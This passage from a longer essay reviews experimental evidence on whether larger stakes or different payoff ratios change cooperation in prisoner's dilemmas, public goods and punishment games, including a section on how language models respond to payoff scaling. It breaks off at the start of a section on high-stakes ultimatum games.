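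This comparison is flawed because people could give part of the money in the single game but had to give all or none of it in the earlier games. Someone willing to give 300 yen out of 1,000 had no equivalent choice in the earlier games, so an average gift of 31.9% is not the same as a cooperation rate of 31.9%. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge the difference but don't think it undermines their conclusion. The correlations support them to some extent, since what people gave in the single game was more closely related to their choices at 1,500 yen (a correlation of 0.49) than at 800 (0.41) or 300 (0.29).

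The researchers considered two explanations. One is that people look for moral bargains: they want to think of themselves as decent, and they cooperate for evidence that they are when it costs them little money. People offered only one stake can't tell whether cooperating is cheap or expensive by comparison, but people offered several can cooperate at the lowest stakes and defect at the higher ones.

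The other explanation is that people use small stakes to find out whether a stranger is reliable before risking more. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma that the same two people play twice, with a fixed total of money to divide between the rounds, and found that it is best to put less of it in the first round. Even without a second round, players may expect others to be more trustworthy when little is at stake, which makes cooperating for small sums seem safer.

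Yamagishi and colleagues used second movers' behavior to reject the explanation that people cooperate at low stakes to test whether a partner will cooperate. A second mover responding to cooperation already knows the partner's choice and faces no risk, but these players also cooperated less as the stakes rose. Each game also had a new partner, so they had no relationship to build. This is convincing evidence that fear of exploitation doesn't explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. Of the people who defected for 1,500 yen, 75% cooperated for 300 yen in simultaneous play, compared with 60% as second movers. This suggests that the stakes affected behavior less when players knew their partner's choice.

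Ruling out fear doesn't prove that people were buying a good opinion of themselves. A person with a fixed sense of guilt would also repay cooperation only when it was cheap, without thinking about bargains. The contrast with experiments that show each participant only one stake favors the bargain explanation. Those experiments usually find little effect from similar differences in money, whereas a fixed sense of guilt should make the amount matter in both designs. But participants may have reacted to the changing amounts only because they thought they were supposed to, which is a risk in any within-subjects design and would produce the same contrast.

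The researchers partly accept this objection. Seeing several stakes may have made people more aware that their behavior was being studied, and so keener to look good. They argue that this would be an artifact only if people don't care about being good in ordinary life, where they also face temptations of many sizes. They had no direct evidence that the people who became more generous at low stakes were the ones who cared about their image. A questionnaire about self-image before the games could have tested this.

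Yamagishi and colleagues do not expect moral bargain hunting in every situation. They imagine someone who can pay a small sum to save a mouse, a larger one to save a dog and a much larger one to save a person. They suspect few people would pay to save the mouse but let the person die because saving the person cost more. In their experiments, by contrast, large and small gifts differed only in the amount of money, so a person could skip an expensive act of kindness and feel nearly as good about a cheap one.

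The experiments don't show what people do when they face only one decision and the stakes are enormous. Having a low-stakes alternative may make it easier to defect when a lot of money is involved, and without one, some people might cooperate at stakes where they would otherwise have defected. This is conjecture for very large sums, since the highest starting sum in the experiments was $12.50. A related comparison effect may help explain how contestants behaved on *Golden Balls*.

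### Language models

Polachek and colleagues repeated Yamagishi's student experiment with the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, which newer models have since replaced. In each of 400 runs per model, they told the model to imagine that it was a Japanese college student, explained the game, and presented stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen in one of four orders. The instructions stated the payoffs explicitly because the models had failed to work them out correctly in earlier trials.

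None of the models reproduced the human pattern. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose from 53% at the smallest stake to 64% at the largest, and Gemini's rose from 57% to 65%. GPT-4's stayed between 7% and 9%. When Polachek and colleagues described the same game in more abstract terms, GPT-4 never cooperated in 1,189 valid answers.

The order of the games mattered more than the money. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whichever stakes came first. If the researchers had used only rising stakes, as in Yamagishi's first experiment, larger sums would have appeared to make the models cooperate less, and the models would have seemed to resemble people.

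Newer models do react to the size of the payoffs, but not all in the same direction. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10 and reported that cooperation was sensitive to incentives and differed between English and Vietnamese. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran a much larger test of 200,000 decisions, with five models, five languages and ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000.

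In this test, each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself and knew when the game would end. The instructions described a criminal interrogation and asked the player to keep its penalties low. At the normal scale, each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got no penalty and the other player got 10. That penalty of 10 became 0.1 at the smallest scale and 10,000 at the largest. Each player also received the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

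The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns give the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the extra line was "cooperative" instead of "selfish".

| Model | Range of cooperation rates | Effect of "cooperative", scales of 0.01 and 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", scales of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% to 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
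| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% to 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% to 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% to 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% to 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected at the smallest payoff scales and mostly cooperated at the normal one. GPT also cooperated more as the payoffs grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Most of the change occurred at or below the normal scale, and raising payoffs from normal to 1,000 times normal had no consistent effect across models.

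Han and colleagues conclude that this differs from people's responses to stakes, which are usually weaker and tend to go in one direction within a given game. They suggest several possible causes, including the rarity of small decimals in text, differences in how companies train their models, and a distorted version of human behavior learned from writing. The first is plausible because the effect is concentrated among decimals. A model that cooperates more when told to be selfish has also probably not interpreted the instructions as the experimenters intended. In a story about an interrogation, it might take "cooperative" to mean helping the police, although the experiment does not test this. The penalties were also only numbers in a prompt, with no real consequences for the models.

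Raising the risk of a disaster had even less influence in a group game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, everyone risked losing their remaining units. The researchers used "stakes" to mean the probability of this loss, which they varied from 0% to 100% while keeping the amounts constant. Below a 50% risk, contributing nothing gave the group the highest expected payoff.

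Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero, and four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, yet they hardly changed what they contributed. Most contributed less at zero risk when the instructions stated that only their own final payoff mattered, and this instruction affected their contributions more than the level of risk did.

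## Temptation relative to the other payoffs

A social dilemma can become harder even if the players' combined payoffs stay the same. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $2 each if both defect, while a defector who exploits a cooperator gets $4 and leaves the other $1. If the exploiter instead gets $5 and the cooperator nothing, their combined payoff is still $5. But exploiting a cooperator now gains a player $2 instead of $1 compared with mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector loses $2 instead of $1 compared with mutual defection.

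Yamagishi and colleagues varied the amounts in their Tokyo experiments but kept the proportions the same. Other researchers have varied the proportions while keeping the sums small.

### Measuring the payoffs

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared prisoner's dilemmas using three ratios:

- Risk, (P − S)/P, is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a defector.
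- Temptation, (T − R)/T, is the share of the highest payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator.
- Efficiency, (R − P)/R, is the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that each player loses if both defect.

An older measure, the K-index, uses all four payoffs. Anatol Rapoport proposed it in 1967 as (R − P)/(T − S), the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means less conflict between a player's own interest and the joint interest.

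| Payoffs | Risk | Temptation | Efficiency | K-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix: $5, $3, $1, $0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Every payoff times 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Only T raised, from $5 to $10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| $10 added to every payoff | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

None of the indices changes when every payoff grows a thousandfold, so they can't explain any drop in cooperation when the stakes rise from $5 to $5,000. Raising T alone increases temptation and halves the K-index. Adding $10 to every payoff makes the first three indices drop sharply, because each is a difference between payoffs divided by a whole payoff. The K-index is one difference divided by another, so the extra $10 cancels out.

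The indices miss some differences between games. Risk equals 1 whenever an exploited cooperator gets nothing, however much mutual defection pays. Games with the same K-index can also present very different choices. Payoffs of $5, $4.50, $2.50 and $0 give a K-index of 0.40, the same as the standard matrix, but exploiting a cooperator gains only 50 cents and cooperating with a defector loses $2.50. Gächter and colleagues note that several experiments have found different cooperation rates in games with the same K-index.

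### Risk or temptation

Mengel pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games, while temptation best explained the differences between finitely repeated games, in which the same people play each other for a limited number of rounds.

The result for repeated games fits the theory fairly well. The minimum discount factor for cooperation between selfish players depends on T, R and P but not on S, so the loss from being exploited once doesn't affect it. Strictly, that condition applies only to games without a known last round. But *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2015), an earlier version of the meta-study, also found that players resisted temptation better in longer games, as expected if they care about their reputations.

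In an LSE blog post, Mengel concluded that people usually fail to cooperate in one-shot games because they worry about exploitation, and that greed matters less. One example was *Golden Balls*, where choosing to split costs a contestant nothing if the other steals. Mengel suggested that this low risk explains why contestants cooperate so often, and that policymakers should try to reduce the risk of cooperating before the temptation to defect. But second movers in Yamagishi's study cooperated less as the sums rose, even when they faced no risk of exploitation.

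Mengel's result for one-shot games also depends on which games count as prisoner's dilemmas. Gächter and colleagues re-analyzed the 73 games in the data that people had played once or with changing partners. Across all 73, raising the risk index from 0 to 1 was associated with a fall in cooperation of 25.5 percentage points, while temptation was unrelated to cooperation. Seven games did not satisfy T > R > P > S, mostly because P equaled S. Without them, the fall was 14.2 points.

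In the 36 games that also satisfied 2R > T + S, the fall was 4.5 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of temptation was much larger in this group, but too imprecise to be informative because there were so few games. Higher efficiency was associated with more cooperation in every version of the analysis, though the evidence was weak among the 36 games.

Gächter and colleagues suggest a reason why risk seemed to matter more in the games that fail the second condition. If a defector and a cooperator together earn at least as much as two cooperators, people who care about the total may not mind being the only cooperator, as long as S isn't too low. The games with P equal to S, however, are weak prisoner's dilemmas like those on television. Mengel's finding about risk may therefore be more useful for comparing game shows with laboratory games than for comparing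 standard prisoner's dilemmas with each other.

### Changing one feature at a time

Pooled studies differ in their instructions and participants as well as in their payoffs. Experiments avoid that problem, but most earlier ones changed two features of the payoffs at once. In a 2016 experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, people cooperated more as R rose. A higher R makes mutual cooperation more valuable and defecting less tempting. Raising R from $3 to $4 in the standard matrix increases efficiency from 0.67 to 0.75 and reduces temptation from 0.40 to 0.20, so it is unclear which change people responded to.

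Gächter and colleagues designed eight games to separate these effects. R was always 500 units. T was 600 or 800, which made the temptation index 0.17 or 0.38. P was 400 or 200, which made the efficiency index 0.20 or 0.60. They chose S to make the risk index 0.55 or 0.90, so S was 90 or 20 when P was 200, and 180 or 40 when P was 400. The eight games cover every combination of these index values, so for each index, four pairs of games differ in that index but not in the other two.

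They recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play all eight games. Participants learned no results until the end, when the computer picked one game at random for payment. Average earnings were £4.79 for the students and $5.00 for the online workers. In a second experiment, 1,609 online workers each played only one of the eight games. Including 62 students from a preliminary experiment, the study had 1,993 participants.

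For each index, the table compares average cooperation in the four games at the higher level with that in the four games at the lower level, in percentage points.

| Change in the payoffs | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temptation | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Higher efficiency | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| Higher risk | −2 | −3 | −1 |

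Risk had no significant effect on cooperation in any group, and temptation had one only among people who played all eight games. Efficiency, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, was the only one of the three that raised cooperation in both designs. It was also the only significant predictor in the preliminary experiment, where 62 students played 15 games with a wider range of payoffs and cooperated between 37% and 77% of the time.

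Because the risk index is a ratio, keeping it constant while P doubled also doubled the number of units a cooperator could lose to a defector. People might therefore have cooperated less in the low-efficiency games because they had more to lose. The larger possible loss is unlikely to explain much, though, since increasing it had little effect when efficiency stayed the same.

Gächter and colleagues suggest that people who see several games respond to temptation because the contrast between games draws attention to it. Someone who sees the reward for defecting change from 600 to 800 notices the extra 200, but someone who sees only 800 has nothing to compare it with. The same could be true of Yamagishi's participants. People who saw several games may also have thought that the researchers expected them to respond to the changes. The experiment in which each person played one game doesn't rule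 out a small effect. Its margin of error is consistent with higher temptation reducing cooperation by as much as 5 points, though not by the 11 points found among the workers who played all eight games.

The researchers argue that risk has a weak effect because it matters only to people who think the other player will probably defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway. Higher efficiency could matter because it makes the equal and mutually profitable outcome stand out more, appeals to people who want a large total payoff, and may lead players to expect cooperation from each other. The researchers asked participants how likely the other player was to cooperate, and estimated that these expectations accounted for 37% of the efficiency effect among the students and 15% among workers who played a single game, so most of the effect seems to come from something else.

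Depending on the index, 30% to 43% of those who played all eight games also contradicted themselves at least once, for example by cooperating when temptation was high but defecting when it was low, even though nothing else relevant had changed.

### How the conclusion changed

An earlier version of this research, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), concluded that temptation had the largest impact on cooperation and that curbing it was most important. The 2021 version, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues), still ranked temptation first, reporting that it reduced cooperation in both of its experiments, where every participant played many games. The 2024 version added the experiment in which each person played only one game. In that experiment, the effect of temptation disappeared but the effect of efficiency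 remained.

Even in the earlier results, temptation did not clearly have a larger effect than efficiency. An increase of 0.1 in the temptation index lowered students' cooperation by 4.1 points, while the same increase in the efficiency index raised it by 2.5 points. But moving the temptation index by 0.1 takes a larger change in money. The gain from exploiting a cooperator and the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection each rose from 100 to 300 units between their low and high levels. Students responded about equally to these two changes, and only the online workers responded more to temptation.

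The three papers therefore suggest different remedies: making cooperation less risky (Mengel), making defection less profitable (the 2020 version), and making mutual cooperation more valuable relative to mutual defection (the 2024 version). The last remedy has the best experimental support for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but it did not carry over well to groups.

### Larger benefits without more cooperation

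Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, ran public goods games with 2,232 people, each of whom made a single decision. In the simpler of their two experiments, four players each received 100 units, worth £2 or €2, and the marginal per capita return was 0.4 or 0.8. In a third version, the return was 0.8 and each player received 50 units. The table gives a player's payoffs in four cases. The K-index is calculated with the method in *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, which treats these payoffs as R, P, T and S.

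| Endowment and return | All contribute everything (R) | Nobody contributes (P) | Only this player keeps everything (T) | Only this player contributes (S) | K-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, 0.4 | 160 | 100 | 220 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 100 units, 0.8 | 320 | 100 | 340 | 80 | 0.85 |
| 50 units, 0.8 | 160 | 50 | 170 | 40 | 0.85 |

Doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 makes cooperation much more attractive. A player who contributes all 100 units loses 20 units instead of 60, and the K-index rises by more than its entire range in the eight games of Gächter and colleagues (0.13 to 0.59). Yet people contributed 0.7 percentage points less of their endowment at the higher return. With the smaller endowment, they contributed 4.7 points more at the higher return. Neither difference was statistically significant. Average contributions were between 40% and 50% in every version, among British adults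 online, Austrian students online and Austrian students in a laboratory.

The researchers had first found this in their more complicated experiment, where four people could contribute and four others benefited. In one version, the beneficiaries could pay to raise the return before the contributors decided. In 62 of 80 groups they paid enough to raise it all the way to 0.8, but the contributors did not give significantly more. According to the University of Innsbruck's *One-time Cooperation Decisions Unaffected by Increased Benefits to Society*, the researchers couldn't believe their results at first and checked the data several times. They then ran the simpler experiment to see whether the result held.

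Confusion probably doesn't explain it. Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before continuing, and only 2.8% said afterwards that they had not fully understood the task. Their behavior also matched their stated motives. People who said they wanted to increase everyone's earnings contributed about 24 points more than others, and people who said they distrusted the group contributed about 15 points less.

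Expectations offer a better explanation. Participants who expected more from others contributed more themselves, but those facing the higher return didn't expect more from others than those facing the lower one. A conditional cooperator with unchanged expectations has no reason to give more just because others would benefit more. In repeated games, unlike those with a single decision, a contribution can also encourage others to contribute later, and the reward for doing so grows with the return. Earlier experiments with repeated rounds found first-round differences of 17 to 30 points for similar changes in the return.

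Struwe and colleagues conclude that findings from the prisoner's dilemma do not simply carry over to public goods games, but the conflict with Gächter and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Gächter's team made cooperation more valuable by lowering P and keeping R the same. The closest equivalent is the public goods game with 50 units, which halves the payoff when nobody contributes and keeps the payoff from full cooperation at 160. Contributions there were 4.7 points higher, and the margin of error runs from about 1 point lower to 10 points higher, which includes the 8-point effect in the single-game prisoner's dilemma. People may respond more to making mutual defection worse than to making mutual cooperation better. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the share of money contributed is a different measure from the share of people who cooperate.

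### How well ratios predict cooperation

As expected, Jin and colleagues found in their much larger collection of experiments that people cooperated more when their interests conflicted less. According to the supplement, increasing the K-index from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to about 54% in games without communication. Among public goods games alone, increasing the return from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise contributions of 45% to about 52%. This increase of about 7 points is slightly less than the 8 points that Struwe and colleagues' pooled sample could reliably detect, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of the return, but it does suggest that the effect in a single decision is small.

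The K-index explained only 1.8% of the variation in cooperation between studies, after allowing for differences in methods and participants. Communication explained 3.6%, while rewards and punishments explained 3.4%. Communication raised cooperation more when interests conflicted more strongly. At a K-index of 0.2, it would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to about 67%, but at 0.8 only to about 58%. This difference was less certain when the researchers counted only games between real people.

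Other ratios do little better. Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, tested selected indices on 280 results from prisoner's dilemmas. Each explained between 0% and 7.57% of the variation in cooperation, and those that measure the incentive to cooperate were the most consistent. An index can fit much better within a single research program. The K-index explained 26% of the variation between the 24 average cooperation rates in Gächter's main experiments, which used nearly identical instructions and procedures. Across laboratories, differences in participants and procedures seem to affect cooperation far more than the payoffs do.

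Whether ratios predict cooperation better than amounts depends on whether people see several amounts or only one game. Yamagishi's participants saw several amounts and responded to them in a way that ratios alone can't explain. When people see only one game, the gain from mutual cooperation relative to mutual defection predicts cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma weakly but fairly reliably, while differences of a few dollars usually matter little. Ratios are therefore a modestly better predictor than amounts when the sums are small.

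That advantage may not last at high stakes. Gächter's single-game participants earned $3.13 on average, so the difference between low and high temptation was worth very little to them. If avoiding guilt is worth a roughly fixed amount of money to a player, they weigh that amount against T − R in dollars, which depends on both the ratio and the scale of the payoffs. The same increase in the temptation index could then have no visible effect in a $3 game but a large effect in a $3 million game.

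## Public goods and punishment with stakes worth days or weeks of income

Researchers have run public goods games in poorer countries with stakes worth several days' pay. Kocher and colleagues compared two stake sizes in Cape Town. They knew of only one earlier experiment that had tested whether stake size affects contributions.

### Contributions at five times the stakes

The 120 students, whose average age was 15.9, played in groups of four for either 1.5 rand per unit (low stakes) or 7.5 rand (high stakes). The researchers assigned them to the two rates at random and overlapped the sessions so that students couldn't hear about the other rate.

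Each student played two games, deciding in each how much of 20 units to contribute. The first game had no punishment. In the second, which they played with different partners, students could pay to punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. They did not know the result of the first game when they played the second, and they stayed anonymous throughout.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
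|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, no punishment | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| Average contribution, punishment possible | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| Share of students who punished | 25% | 17% |
| Average points given to a student they punished | 1.96 | 1.85 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and contributions varied about as much from student to student at both rates.

The earlier experiment had suggested that people contribute less at high stakes. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) describes a series of games run by telephone and mail, mostly with high school students in Madison, Wisconsin. In the basic version, each student had 225 tokens and believed that 79 others were making the same decision. Students earned 1 cent for each token they kept. Each token they contributed earned about 2.2 cents for the whole group, of which the contributor received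 less than a thirtieth of a cent. The students still contributed 42% of their tokens on average. In a version first published in 1980, Marwell and Ames made every token worth five times as much, and contributions fell to somewhere between 28% and 35%.

The uncertainty comes from the interviewers, who explained the instructions to each student by telephone, tested the student's understanding and later recorded the decision, so they had plenty of opportunity to influence it. Some interviewers in the high-stakes version were new, and for the only time in the series, results differed systematically between interviewers. The figure is 28% with all the interviews and 35% with only those by more experienced interviewers. Marwell and Ames thought the higher figure was probably more accurate. Using it reduces the fall from 14 points to 7.

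Contributions did not fall in another game in the series. Students who had played before contributed 47% of their tokens when the tokens were worth twice as much as in the basic version. This is weak evidence about stakes because the students' experience had changed along with the money.

### What the money was worth

At high stakes, the Cape Town students earned the equivalent of 14 to 68 hours of casual work, or about two to eight working days. At low stakes they earned about a fifth as much, 65.45 rand on average. Kocher and colleagues had aimed for an hour of the high-stakes session to pay roughly a day's wage. The players were teenagers, most of whom presumably didn't have to support a household, so adults who do might have behaved differently.

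Average earnings also overstate how much a student could gain by free riding. Half of each contribution came back to the contributor, so a student gained only 10 units by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. This was 75 rand at high stakes (about $12.30, or 3 to 15 hours of casual work) and 15 rand at low stakes.

In dollars, the larger amount is almost the same as the $12.50 that cooperating cost at the highest stake in Yamagishi's Tokyo experiment. That experiment also raised the stakes fivefold, and cooperation fell, but its participants saw several amounts, while the Cape Town students each saw only one. If people react mainly to the contrast between stakes, we would expect these different results, although the two experiments also differed in the game, the country and the players' ages.

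The Cape Town result doesn't fit well with the idea that people feel a fixed amount of guilt about free riding. Students in the first game gave up about 5 rand on average at low stakes and about 25 rand at high stakes, after subtracting what they got back from their own contributions. If avoiding that guilt had been worth only a fixed few rand to them, contributions should have fallen sharply at the higher exchange rate. Concerns that grow in proportion to the money, as in the linear version of inequity aversion, would leave the percentage contributed unchanged.

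### How large an effect the experiments could miss

With only 60 students at each exchange rate, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose that individual contributions had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. This is realistic, because the standard deviations in the basic and high-stakes games in Madison were 67 and 72 tokens out of 225, or 30% and 32%. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

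30 × √(2/60) ≈ 5.5 points

At the usual 5% significance level, the Cape Town experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 15 points, from 34% to 19%, because that is about 2.8 times its standard error. It had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 24%. The observed fall was 1.5 points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 9.

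The Madison result is even less precise. If the high-stakes version had 32 participants, like the basic version, the standard error is 7.5 points. A fall of 7 points could then easily be due to chance, and even a fall of 14 points would not quite be statistically significant.

An average of the two experiments, weighted toward the larger one and using the 7-point figure for Madison, shows cooperation falling by about 3 points when stakes rise fivefold. The margin of error runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 5. This rough calculation suggests that cooperation does not collapse at the higher stakes, though it could still fall by up to about a third.

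Kocher and colleagues went further and concluded that results from ordinary laboratory stakes can be extrapolated to large ones. Other researchers have relied on similarly little evidence. Han and colleagues, in a comparison of language models with people, cited a single study for the claim that contributions to public goods change little with the stakes.

A more precise experiment would not have been very expensive. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 565 people at each stake size, and paying them all at the Cape Town rates would cost about $37,000. Struwe and colleagues recruited 2,232 people for their public goods experiments.

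### Costly punishment

Groups can deter free riding through costly punishment, in which a player pays from their own earnings to reduce someone else's. A selfish player never punishes in a one-shot game, because it costs money and there is no later round in which the free rider could behave better. But people often punish anyway, and players who expect this may contribute more.

In Cape Town, a student could give up to ten punishment points to each of the other three group members. Each point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3 units. These amounts were 1.5 and 4.5 rand at low stakes, and 7.5 and 22.5 rand at high stakes.

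Students who punished gave their targets almost as many points at high stakes as at low stakes, so they spent about 14 rand per target at high stakes and 3 rand at low stakes. If they had been willing to spend only a fixed amount of rand on punishing someone, or had wanted to take a fixed amount from a free rider, they would have bought about 80% fewer points at high stakes. The desire to punish, like the willingness to contribute, seems to have grown with the stakes.

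But fewer students punished at high stakes, about 10 (17%) compared with about 15 (25%) at low stakes. A gap this large would often arise by chance, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only a fall to about 6% or lower. Kocher and colleagues also noticed that students at high stakes reacted less strongly to group members who had contributed far less than they had. Higher stakes may therefore weaken punishment of the worst free riders, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

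The possibility of punishment appears to have encouraged contributions about equally at both stakes. Average contributions were higher in the game with punishment than in the game without it, by 7 points at low stakes and 8 points at high stakes. However, the game with punishment always came second, so having already made one decision may explain part of the increase. Students who had contributed a lot did most of the punishing, and they mainly targeted free riders, but a few free riders punished contributors.

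### Several days' income in Honduras

Adults in poor villages have cooperated more than the Cape Town students did. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran a public goods game with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras, where a typical rural cash income is about $2 a day. Participants played ten rounds in anonymous groups of five. In each round they received 12 lempiras and could put any part of this money in a pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among the group. Session payouts ranged from $3.75 to $11.09, or about two to six days' income.

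On average, the villagers contributed 53% of their money. Contributions fell from slightly more than 7 lempiras in the first round to about 6 in the last. The number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything hardly changed.

Each decision involved much less money than the whole session. Keeping all 12 lempiras in a round, instead of contributing them, gained a player 7.2 lempiras, or about a seventh of a day's income. Doing this in all ten rounds would gain about a day and a half's income if the others didn't contribute less in response. But players did respond to each other, typically giving about 1 lempira more in the next round when the rest of the group raised their average contribution by 1 lempira. Even selfish players might therefore have contributed at first to keep others contributing, which makes these results hard to compare with one-shot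 games.

Papamichalis and colleagues used only one stake size and cited the Cape Town experiment to argue that different stakes would probably not have changed their main findings. Their data allow an indirect test, because the same 12 lempiras matter more to a poor household than to a richer one. About 44% of participants reported food insecurity, but neither this nor household wealth reliably predicted contributions once the researchers controlled for village friendships and conflicts. This is some evidence against a strong effect of stakes relative to wealth, but the researchers did not assign wealth at random, and no single decision was worth much even to the poorest players.

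### A week's wages in Liberia

*Can Development Aid Contribute to Social Cohesion after Civil War?* (Fearon, Humphreys and Weinstein, 2009) describes a public goods game in northern Liberia that involved close to a week's wages in a single decision. The researchers selected 24 people at random in each of 83 communities and gave each of them 300 Liberian dollars, worth about US$5. The players decided privately how much to keep and how much to give to a community project. The researchers doubled the contributions of half the players and multiplied those of the other half by five.

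Nearly two-thirds of the 1,979 players gave everything, and 10% kept everything. Givers sacrificed much more relative to income than in Cape Town or Honduras, because each shared the benefits with the whole community. For example, if 300 people benefited equally from a project, a player who gave 300 dollars that became 600 would get back benefits worth only 2 dollars.

This is the best evidence from public goods games that many people will give up a substantial part of their income for a group. But the setting differed from an anonymous laboratory game in several ways that probably encouraged giving. The communities had a week to choose a project and discuss how to play. Nobody could pressure particular players in advance, because the communities didn't know who would be selected, but players may have worried about what would happen afterward. In one community, leaders gathered people after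 the game and asked them how much they had given. The researchers then strengthened anonymity protections elsewhere.

The players may also have been trying to impress aid organizations. Fearon and Humphreys (2017), in *Why do women co-operate more in women's groups?*, found that women gave 83% of their money when all the players were women, compared with 73% when half were men. They suggest that many players wanted to show potential donors that their community was public-spirited, and that women playing only with other women felt they were representing the women of the village.

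People may also contribute more when the proceeds go to a shared project. In one experiment by Marwell and Ames, new university students believed they were playing with the future residents of their dormitory floor. With the same stakes, they contributed 43% when each person would receive a share of the proceeds in cash and 84% when the group had to spend the proceeds together, for instance on a party or a hi-fi.

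Other features of the Liberian game had smaller effects. Players whose contributions the researchers multiplied by five gave about 6 percentage points more of their money than players whose contributions were doubled. Living in a community that had taken part in an aid program with elected development committees had about the same effect. Fearon and colleagues did not test amounts other than 300 dollars, so it is unclear whether people would have given a larger share of a day's wages or a smaller share of a year's.

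No public goods experiment seems to have compared small stakes with stakes worth several weeks' income in the same population, although bargaining and trust experiments in poor countries have come closer. Marwell and Ames expected contributions to become improbable once the stakes were high enough, and asked who would risk a certain $100,000 for a possible but unlikely $220,000. Their example combines the temptation to keep the money with the fear that others will keep theirs, and people might risk more if they were confident that the rest of the group would contribute.

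## Bargaining, giving and trust with months of income at stake

Researchers have used much larger stakes in games about dividing money than in public goods games, again mostly by working in countries where wages are low. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999) describes experiments run in 1994 in Indonesia, where annual output per person was then $670, less than 3% of the American figure. About $100 was three times the average participant's monthly spending.

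### Three related games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Rejections show how much money people will give up to punish or avoid unfair treatment.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the split. Because the recipient can't retaliate, the game isolates generosity, or at least the wish to look generous.

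In the trust game, a sender can pass money to a receiver, and the experimenter multiplies it before the receiver decides how much to return. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

Only the trust game is close to a social dilemma. It resembles a sequential prisoner's dilemma, because both players can gain if the sender trusts and the receiver repays, but a selfish receiver keeps everything. A gift in the dictator game transfers money without creating any. The ultimatum game creates no joint gain either, but rejecting an offer is similar to costly punishment in a public goods game.

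Ultimatum offers are hard to interpret because a proposer may be fair or may only fear rejection. Fear seems to matter a lot. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) describes a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues with $10 pots. About 75% of proposers offered half in the ultimatum game, while only 21% of dictators gave half or more.

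### Refusing an unfair offer

Someone who would reject a penny out of $10 might well accept $10,000 out of $10 million, although both offers are 0.1% of the pot. Cameron credits the economist Lester Telser with the argument that people should reject unfair offers less often as the stakes grow, because rejecting them means giving up more money. Rabin's theory of fairness also implies that responders stop rejecting low offers once the pot is large enough. Cameron points out that the theory doesn't predict what proposers will offer, because any division that the responder accepts can be a Nash equilibrium.

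Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, tested the effect of stakes in the Slovak Republic with pots of 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns. The largest pot was worth 62.5 hours' wages, or just over a quarter of the average monthly wage. Each of the 82 proposers and 82 responders played ten games for the same stake, with a different opponent each time.

| Pot | Average offer in the first game | Offers rejected, all ten games | Offers below half rejected, all ten games |
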